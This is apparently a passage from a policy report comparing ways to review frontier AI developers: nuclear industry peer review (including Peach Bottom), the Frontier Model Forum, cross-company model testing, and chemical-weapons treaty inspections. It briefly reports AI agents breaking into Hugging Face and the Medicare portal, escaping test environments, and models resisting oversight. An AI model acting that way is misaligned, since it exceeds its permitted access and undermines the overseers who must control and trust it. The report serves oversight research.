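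WANO sends the report to the plant and the company that runs it, and does not publish it. In an interview with EPRI Journal (2017), WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, said the association had begun giving the head of each member company a confidential numerical score after a review. He hoped that these company heads would discuss their scores with each other, which suggests they were still free to keep them private.

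WANO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor. It could expel a member that refused to admit a review team, but then it would lose access to a plant that probably needed reviewing.

### INPO's leverage

INPO uses embarrassment more than WANO does. It rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and its president has shown the ratings to chief executives at an annual meeting. The head of a company with a poor plant has to sit among executives who could lose their businesses if that plant had an accident.

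The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), also has an interest in INPO's evaluations. NEIL is a mutual company owned by the utilities it insures. As a condition of insurance, it asked the Philadelphia Electric Company to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors, and the company agreed in November 1984. INPO's ratings have also affected owners' premiums. An operator that refused INPO's evaluations would therefore have trouble insuring its plant.

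The last source of pressure is the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Unlike INPO, it has the legal power to stop a reactor. A company that ignores INPO's warnings may later hear the same criticism from the NRC, which controls its licence.

### The confrontation over Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric tested all three kinds of leverage at its two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC, accepting responsibility in a covering note but saying the letter raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988).

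INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives. It returned early, in December 1985, and put the plant in its lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The managers responded so defensively to the INPO team's findings that Pate sent another letter about it. In April 1986 he met the top two executives privately after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its staff on them.

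The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November 1986. But INPO saw some improvement that autumn and raised the plant's rating to 4.

Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's evaluators had not discovered this. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric, one for each shift, to make the operators more professional. They tried without success to tell the company's managers what they were seeing, then went to the NRC. The NRC also faulted plant and corporate management for failing to identify and correct the problem, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

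INPO and the company still disagreed after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC in August 1987 without properly consulting them. The company blamed the plant's operators, while INPO and the panel blamed head office. In September INPO put Peach Bottom back in its lowest category. At a meeting in October, the chief executive in effect asked the INPO team why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

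In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation of the sleeping, and the company refused. Pate called the chief operating officer and insisted that INPO, as a safety organisation, had an "inherent right" to the facts. After a long conversation, the company gave in. The INPO reviewer found a stack of interview records about seven inches thick but no written analysis. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

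In his letter, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to give copies to NEIL and to the plant's co-owners, and to show it to senior NRC officials. According to TMIA (2019), a campaign group that monitors Pennsylvania's reactors, Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after the criticism had become public. The NRC noted that the company's restart plan responded to INPO's findings as well as the NRC's own. Peach Bottom stayed shut for about two years.

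INPO's ratings and private meetings alone had failed for more than two years. The company changed its leadership only after the NRC had shut down its reactors and Pate had bypassed the executives and gone to the board. INPO still played an important part because it could see that the trouble came from head office and had three years of evidence to prove it. It also used its position to obtain records that the company wanted to withhold, which none of the reviewers that OpenAI and Anthropic invited in 2026 could do.

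### Secrecy and candour

The main criticism of industry peer review is that companies learn which plants are dangerous, while the people living nearby, who bear much of the risk, do not. INPO put Peach Bottom in its lowest category more than a year before the NRC closed the plant, and its neighbours had no way of knowing about the rating.

Critical Mass Energy Project, an American campaign group, went to court to make the NRC release safety reports that INPO had given the agency voluntarily and in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO did not normally release such information publicly. The judges wanted organisations to keep sharing information with the government, and publication would have given INPO a reason to stop.

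Operators defend secrecy on similar grounds. A control-room supervisor will describe a mistake more freely to a colleague from another plant if the account will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and reviewers can write more bluntly. INPO's reports on Peach Bottom were blunt, but executives were able to ignore them, partly because hardly anyone else could read them.

Pate's letter suggests a compromise in which a report would stay confidential at first but go to the insurer, the regulator and the board if the company failed to act. An AI industry body could copy this, but it would have to decide whether to send such reports to foreign governments too.

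### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has the legal form of an American trade association, according to Longterm Wiki, and its members fund it. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba appear not to have joined.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must develop frontier models, show a commitment to making them safe, and help with the Forum's work, Torres reported at the launch in *Tech Titans Forge New Frontier*. The published conditions do not include admitting reviewers.

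The Forum's closest equivalent to INPO's work is the exchange of warnings. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Members can tell each other about weaknesses in models and about attackers and their methods. They can also share information about "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to act without human control (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*).

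An agreement like this could prevent another Davis-Besse. If one developer found that its agents could escape from a common type of test environment, the others could check their own. But the scheme is voluntary, so a company can keep quiet about an embarrassing incident. It also includes no check on whether recipients act on a warning, which was one of INPO's complaints about Peach Bottom.

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) explained that information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different tools that work badly when people confuse them. This useful distinction also shows how little the Forum's own scheme would do for outsiders. Australia needed a report about the Medicare breach, and an exchange of technical warnings among developers would not have provided one.

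The Frontier Model Forum lists an August 2025 technical report on outside assessment, alongside others on testing dangerous capabilities and on safeguards. These reports could give reviewers some of the common standards they lack.

As of late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum has not announced a review of any member, and its published functions do not include rating or disciplining members. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers became involved because OpenAI allowed it.

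### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Two of the Forum's members had already tried something closer to peer review on their own. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in late August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for habits such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting oversight. It found that o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On some factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer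 up to 70% of the time, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

Each company was willing to publish a competitor's criticism of its own products. But the exercise consisted of model tests, and neither company opened its incident logs or let the other interview its staff. The tests also did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results came out.

In the weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. A review that lasted months would have to continue through disputes like this between commercial rivals.

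The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. In September 2026, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Musk proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, so the practice had evidently not become routine.

### What the Forum lacks

The Forum could adopt membership rules like WANO's, but it would have trouble enforcing them. A member that disliked a review could resign and keep selling its models, just as xAI sells its models without being a member. Some developers outside the Forum release models that anyone can download, and they would gain customers if reviews slowed the members down.

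AI developers buy insurance, but unlike the reactor owners who belong to NEIL, they do not own an insurer that pays for each other's accidents and can demand safety reports in return. If the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, federal law also requires the owners of all other American reactors to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers do not have to contribute when a competitor's agent causes damage, for example by hacking a hospital.

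Frontier AI also lacks the kind of regulator that mattered at Peach Bottom. The US government can restrict exports of a model, but AI developers hold no licence that it could withdraw for bad safety management. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market, so an industry body might in principle send it a letter like Pate's, but the body's American members would be unlikely to approve.

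It is harder to say whether one developer's trouble hurts the others. The June export order suggests not, because it took Anthropic's newest models off the market and left OpenAI's on sale, which gave OpenAI an opportunity. By the autumn, however, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that agents had escaped from test environments, as Fladgate reports, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed Anthropic's call for a slower pace. They may have feared that the next serious incident would lead governments to restrict every developer. American utilities reached that conclusion after a single accident, but their reactors seemed much alike to the public, whereas a business choosing between ChatGPT and Claude sees a difference.

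### What a competitor would learn

American utilities in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a manager who reviewed another utility's plant could copy its better way of running a control room without taking its customers. An OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic could learn a better way of training models, which might be a trade secret worth billions of dollars.

Competitors could take part in some parts of a review much more easily than others. When INPO examined Philadelphia Electric's head office in October 1987, it brought two executives from other utilities to advise its team. An AI industry body could do the same when reviewing who approves a release, how staff report problems or how quickly the company tells victims of an incident. It would be harder to let competitors see training data or model architecture, which Anthropic generally does not share even with METR.

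A permanent staff would help. The body could employ its own reviewers, bar them from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave, and share only general lessons with members. This would lose some of the value of peer review, because people who have not recently trained a frontier model may miss what a practitioner would notice. Developers would also have to trust the staff not to favour the companies that pay the largest dues.

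### Competition law and the September exemption

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to let reviewers read incident logs would normally be judged under the rule of reason, provided the reviewers did not pass on prices or product plans.

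Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may still deter companies from joint testing and information-sharing that would clearly do good. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, could remedy this fairly simply by issuing guidance confirming that they will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research.

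An industry body takes on more legal risk by disciplining companies than by reviewing them. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue an industry association that had refused its product a seal of approval. The company said its competitors had influenced the tests and that gas suppliers would not serve customers who used unapproved burners. The Forum's members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out much of the world's computing power. If they refused to serve a developer because it had failed a Forum review, that developer could bring a similar case.

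A coordinated slowdown carries still more antitrust risk, since competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies cooperate.

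Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a small group of commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Those rules could apply to Cohere.

OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and could do so under existing law. Some antitrust experts agreed, citing an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information.

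Amodei and Lehane may have had different activities in mind. Amodei also wanted to limit the pace of progress, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him conceding that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a later request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A body that only reviewed its members' safety practices could probably operate without such an exemption. Developers that combine the two requests may make it harder to get official support for safety reviews, which are less controversial.

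### The planned standards authority

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies were planning a separate body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

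According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. But FINRA has leverage because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so a firm it expels must stop that business. The SEC, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and can overturn its decisions. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, and they decided to go ahead alone. Nobody has yet explained what the new authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

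The proposed authority may also start with fewer members than the Forum. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to face the first evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. It was considering several former US officials for senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Appointing them might reassure the US government, but it would give foreign governments less reason to regard the authority as international.

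Certifying auditors is perhaps the authority's most promising function. An auditor that needed the authority's approval to work for any large developer would depend less on the goodwill of one client. The authority would have to be independent of its three founders, since otherwise they could remove an auditor that had embarrassed them.

On 3 December, companies that had signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No reliable report suggests that the new authority had opened by then, so the developers will probably choose their first auditors before anyone can certify them.

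## Treaty secretariats: chemical weapons inspections and proposals for AI

A treaty can subject companies to inspection if their government has joined it, whereas an industry body can review only its own members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and allows foreign inspectors into ordinary commercial plants to check that nobody is making them. A state consents once, when it joins, and must then make its companies admit the inspectors. IAEA missions to nuclear plants, by contrast, need a new invitation every time.

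The treaty has 193 member states. Its secretariat, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). Researchers have proposed several comparable bodies for AI, but governments have not created one.

### Five days' notice at a chemical plant

Suppose a factory in northern England makes 500 tonnes a year of an organic chemical for paint. Nobody suspects it of making weapons, but its equipment might be able to produce toxic chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, or "schedules", of chemicals that matter for weapons, but it also covers plants like this one, which make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains what would happen next.

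The factory first declares its production to the British national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) makes clear that the duty to declare falls on the state, so Britain needs a law requiring companies to supply the figures. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says the authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year. In 2025, 66 of them declared large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals.

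The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit, using software that accounts for each plant's risk and how recently it was inspected. Neither the company nor the British government can influence the choice. The paint factory would get at least 120 hours' notice. A plant handling more dangerous chemicals gets 48 hours, and one handling the most dangerous group can get as little as 24 hours before the team lands in Britain.

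Two to four inspectors usually come, all full-time OPCW employees whom the British government has accepted beforehand. A state can therefore keep out a particular inspector, but it cannot refuse the inspection.

Officials from the national authority meet the team at the airport and check its written mandate, passports and equipment. Two officials and an adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down stay with the inspectors throughout. They help the inspectors get what the treaty entitles them to and stop them from going beyond it. India's national authority, NACWC, sends escort officers ahead to help the plant prepare its opening briefing.

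After the briefing, the inspectors walk round the site. They can visit control rooms, warehouses, laboratories and waste treatment areas, and question the people who work there. They also tend to ask to see the first-aid room, presumably because unusual medicines could mean that staff handle something more toxic than the company has declared. The inspectors have 24 hours at the paint factory and up to 96 hours at a plant with second-schedule chemicals.

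The inspectors next compare the declaration with the company's own records. For listed chemicals they work out a mass balance, which checks that everything the plant made or bought went somewhere. If a plant began the year with 5 tonnes, made 40, sold 30 and used 12, it should have 3 tonnes left:

5 + 40 − 30 − 12 = 3 tonnes

If the tank holds only 1 tonne, the company has to explain the other two.

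**Trade secrets.** A company can use "managed access" to limit what inspectors see. It might cover a piece of equipment, log off unrelated computers or let only one inspector into a sensitive room. It can also let inspectors pick a filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. But the company must still show that it is complying, and the guide warns that using these measures routinely will arouse suspicion. Unauthorised disclosure of what the government learns under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime in Britain.

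The team writes a preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing, and the company and the national authority can correct errors or ask for sensitive details to be removed. Before the inspectors leave, officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking only what the plant has agreed to release. Most discrepancies are small, such as an outdated address. The worst result is an "uncertainty", meaning the inspectors could not confirm compliance because records were missing or the plant had blocked access. All member states treat that as a mark against Britain, and the company could face prosecution.

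Britain received five inspections in 2025, three of them at industrial sites, and all five ended without unresolved issues. The inspections test only whether a declaration is accurate and whether a plant is making banned chemicals. They do not assess how well managers run the plant.

An AI agency could use the same kind of accounting for processor time. A data centre with 10,000 processors has 7.2 million processor-hours available in a 30-day month. If declared training, customer use and idle time account for only 6 million, inspectors would ask how the other 1.2 million were used. That might expose a secret training run, but it would not explain why OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because even accurate declarations of processor use don't show how a company handles incidents.

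### What happens if an American company says no

In the United States, a company can at first refuse entry to the inspectors. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the government to ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". The Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and Congress could not waive that protection for them.

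The company has four hours to decide, according to BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. BIS, the same bureau that runs export controls, then asks a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant and does not have to suspect the company of anything. It has to show, among other things, that:

- the site is one that must report under the treaty and is open to routine inspection;
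- the OPCW selected it by the agreed method;
- the inspection will stay within the treaty's time limits;
- the United States has not reached its annual limits, which include one routine inspection per site for most plants and 20 across the country for the two least sensitive groups.

If the government shows all this, the judge must promptly issue the warrant. The company normally has no chance to argue against it. Wilfully refusing an authorised inspection, or obstructing one, is against the law.

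Congress used the same combination of consent and warrants for some IAEA inspections, as the U.S. Code's *Consents, warrants, and complementary access* sets out. It could do the same for AI, so that OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse an international team but would have to admit it once a judge issued a warrant.

However, Congress also protected companies and the government in ways that would matter more for AI. An inspection cannot extend to research data, personnel data, pricing or patents unless the treaty requires it. A chemical inspector can do a great deal without research data, because the tanks and delivery notes are the main evidence. At an AI developer, excluding research data could put training methods, test results and most of what a reviewer would want to read off limits.

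BIS's rules also keep certain military technology from the inspectors unless the government authorises its release. An AI law would need to specify whether inspectors could see a model that is subject to an export order like the one of June 2026.

The President can also deny any inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such veto, but other members could adopt one too. If an AI law had a similar clause, the home government would again make the final decision on every review.

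Many states have done less than the United States to put the treaty into domestic law. According to OPCW (2026), 131 members have reported laws covering all the initial measures the treaty calls for, 36 have reported laws covering only some of them, and 26 have reported no law or sent no information. Nearly a third of the members may therefore lack the legal power to make their companies do everything they promised under the treaty.

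### Why chemical companies supported inspections

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, backed the treaty even though chemical companies had reason to dislike foreign inspectors. It advised negotiators in Geneva through the 1980s. While the rules could still be changed, companies opened plants for trial inspections and learned which demands would expose trade secrets. British officials also consulted their chemical industry closely before the treaty took effect.

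The industry's reputation was one motive. Iraq had used chemicals from Western suppliers to make the weapons it used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Honest companies wanted a way to show that they had nothing to do with such programmes.

Trade was another reason for the chemical industry to accept inspections. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with states that have not joined. When the US Senate was considering whether to ratify it in 1997, the industry's association estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the country did not join. Inspections looked cheap by comparison, since inspectors would visit most plants rarely and stay for about a day.

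The break-ins of 2026 gave AI developers a similar reputation problem, but no treaty restricts their sales if their government does not join it. They also have more to lose from an inspection. A paint factory's secret recipe is mostly irrelevant to whether the factory is making nerve gas, so managers can hide the recipe from inspectors. How a developer trains its models is both its most valuable secret and a large part of what makes them safe or dangerous.

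### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when an industry and its government do not want inspections. It has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations, created an inspectorate and allowed visits to laboratories and factories.

In July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley told other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without doing much to catch violators. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits. The other members did not go ahead without the United States, and the convention still has no routine inspections.

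The technical objection had some merit. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of material, which leaves traces in stock records, but someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a single vial. A fermenter that makes vaccine one month could make a weapon the next, and a thorough cleaning might remove the evidence. The organism an inspector would want to sample can also be a drug company's most valuable secret.

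AI partly resembles both cases. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to detect than a small laboratory. After training, the weights are a file that someone can copy in full, rather like the vial. Treaty inspectors could probably monitor large data centres more reliably than finished models.

The US position on verification has varied somewhat. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban using an AI verification system. He did not say what the system would inspect.

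### Inspections on suspicion

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites, so a state that wanted to cheat would do it somewhere else. On paper, the convention addresses this by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours.

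When the UK government issued its guide, no state had requested or received a challenge inspection, though Britain and others have practised for one. A request amounts to a public accusation, so if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused gets a clean report. If an American company refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal search warrant based on evidence of a violation, which is stronger protection than the company would have in a routine inspection.

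States have found it easier to invite the OPCW to their own territory. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to collect samples independently, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical the attackers had used. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW did not need Russia's permission because the evidence was in England.

If an AI agency existed, Australia could do the same with the Medicare portal. Foreign experts could examine the government's servers without permission from OpenAI or the United States and establish what the agent had done there. They would still lack the company's logs and emails. But a developer would find it hard to ignore an independent account of the damage, and Australia could compare that account with the company's.

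### Three proposals for AI

Proposals for an AI treaty differ on who deals with the developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) assigns that role to the developer's own government. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The agency would examine whether a country had adequate rules for AI and enforced them. The proposal borrows from international aviation, where a UN agency audits the authorities that oversee airlines.

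In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that a few states could begin by agreeing on standards. To stay certified, a member would have to ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps stop sending those countries advanced chips. Other states would then join to protect their trade. The plan excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

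Under this plan, a developer would not have to admit anyone new, which should make the plan easier to accept. But foreign experts would ask the American regulator how it supervises OpenAI, and might never enter the company itself. Because that supervision is largely voluntary today, the United States would probably fail the review. The other members would then have to decide whether to ban a huge range of American goods, since so many companies use AI.

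Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also relies on national regulators but gives the international body a larger role. His International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the regulators' work, starting from the existing network of safety institutes and moving gradually to trial audits and inspections of data centres. Governments could require a company to submit a risk assessment before a large training run. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for the run.

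Chips would also give the agency its leverage over states. A separate agreement would bar countries without a certified system of AI regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chip imports are easier to police than nuclear material because only one to three companies control many steps in chip production.

The threat would work best against countries that need to import chips and have no control over the supply. It would be weaker against the United States, which designs the leading chips and would have to help enforce the ban. Belfield also accepts that his scheme would lose much of its appeal if developers found ways to train powerful models with much less computing power, or to spread the work over many small sites.

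*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes the most demanding of the three proposals. Its treaty would set a threshold of computing power, above which a developer would have to accept audits of its models, information security and governance. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Two of the paper's three authors belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the danger of human extinction.

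This proposal comes closest to a full safety review, because auditors would look at how the company makes decisions. It would also require the most of the home government, since the United States would have to let a network with foreign members halt an American company's training run.

The threshold would cause arguments too. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The threshold would need regular revision as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Some researchers suggest reviewing it every couple of months, but most treaties take years to amend.

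| Arrangement | Who consents | What a developer or plant must accept | Main pressure on those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states, on joining | OPCW inspectors on site | National law; limits on trade with non-members |
| Trager and colleagues | States that seek certification | Its own government's rules | Bans on imports and perhaps on chip sales |
| Belfield | States that join the agency | Its own government's rules; in time, inspections of data centres | Loss of advanced chips |
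| Scholefield and colleagues | States that join the treaty | Audits of models, security and governance | A pause in development |

None of these plans requires the developer's agreement once its government has joined and passed the necessary laws. Those steps could take years. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, ratified it in 1997 and passed the law on inspections in 1998. Inspectors did not reach American commercial plants until 2000.

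### Lessons from Iran, Syria and Russia

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) argues that inspection agencies depend on the support of powerful states. When the IAEA found that Iran had broken its nuclear commitments, it could only report this to the UN Security Council, which recommended sanctions. Iran later accepted extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Wasil concludes that a change of leadership in one major country can undo an agreement that took years to negotiate.

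Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but its declaration of its stockpile was incomplete. The OPCW spent more than 11 years trying to resolve the gaps. Its investigators have concluded in four reports that the Syrian armed forces used chemical weapons. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia blocked tougher action in the Security Council.

The OPCW made much faster progress after the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities agreed to cooperate. From March 2025, inspectors visited more than 20 locations and collected over 6,000 documents. But when a team went to a site near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, it learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to destroy them at a scrapyard. An AI company's logs could disappear more easily, so a treaty would need to make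 developers preserve them as soon as an incident came to light.

Wasil's third case is Russia, which the United States accused in 2024 of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 but is still a member of the organisation, so Wasil's statement that it "lost its seat on the OPCW" needs qualifying. He is right that a powerful state can break the rules during a war and face little more than sanctions from its opponents.

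These cases show that inspectors cannot force a determined government to comply, but they are weaker evidence against inspecting companies. The Syrian state was hiding its own weapons, whereas the British government gains nothing by protecting a paint factory that breaks the law. A government would have more reason to protect a leading AI developer than a paint factory, particularly if the developer works with its armed forces, but less reason than Syria had to hide its own weapons.

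Wasil still sees value in an agency. He thinks trusted inspectors give governments information they would otherwise lack, and that an agreement can be worthwhile even if it lasts only long enough for researchers to make advanced AI safer. Brundage reaches a similar view in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. Writing during the bombing of Iran, he observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings and that this had not prevented the attack.

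Brundage suggests that an AI agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would find the largest hundred much harder. It might also struggle to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. A nuclear programme may need months to produce a weapon after the decision to build one, while a dangerous change to an AI system could conceivably take minutes. Brundage hopes that AI auditors will eventually help, though nobody yet knows for which risks they would be reliable.

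In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues propose an organisation that would set standards and possibly check compliance, but they concede that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult". They think such monitoring may still be feasible if the major powers come to see the safety of advanced systems as a shared interest.

### The United States and China in late 2026

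The two countries with the most advanced developers have not agreed to anything like this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. An agency that could inspect American companies would be a clear example of what he opposed.

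The administration is more willing to talk to China directly. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

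With an incident channel, a government that found a foreign AI agent in its systems would at least know whom to call, but the officials it reached might know only what the developer had told them. To go further, the two governments could start by agreeing which records their developers must keep after a serious incident, which wouldn't require either government to admit the other's inspectors.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China would like to base in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised shared standards and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries, rather than inspecting companies. Because China proposed the body, Chinese developers might still trust it as a sponsor of reviews more than they would trust a network coordinated by Britain. American developers would be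 unlikely to trust it for the same reason.

A foreign team that wanted to review DeepSeek or Alibaba would need the company's agreement and almost certainly the Chinese government's. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and its state secrets law could cover other records. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, already requires companies to register many public AI services, which gives it more power over developers than any American agency has. It is less clear who would host the reviewers. China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research bodies and has no regulatory powers.

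Foreign testers can run China's open-weight models without permission, but to see the developers' incident logs they would need China to consent on the developers' behalf, as it has for its chemical plants. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has admitted OPCW inspectors to commercial sites for years, under rules that also apply to plants in the United States. It would probably insist on the same reciprocity for AI.
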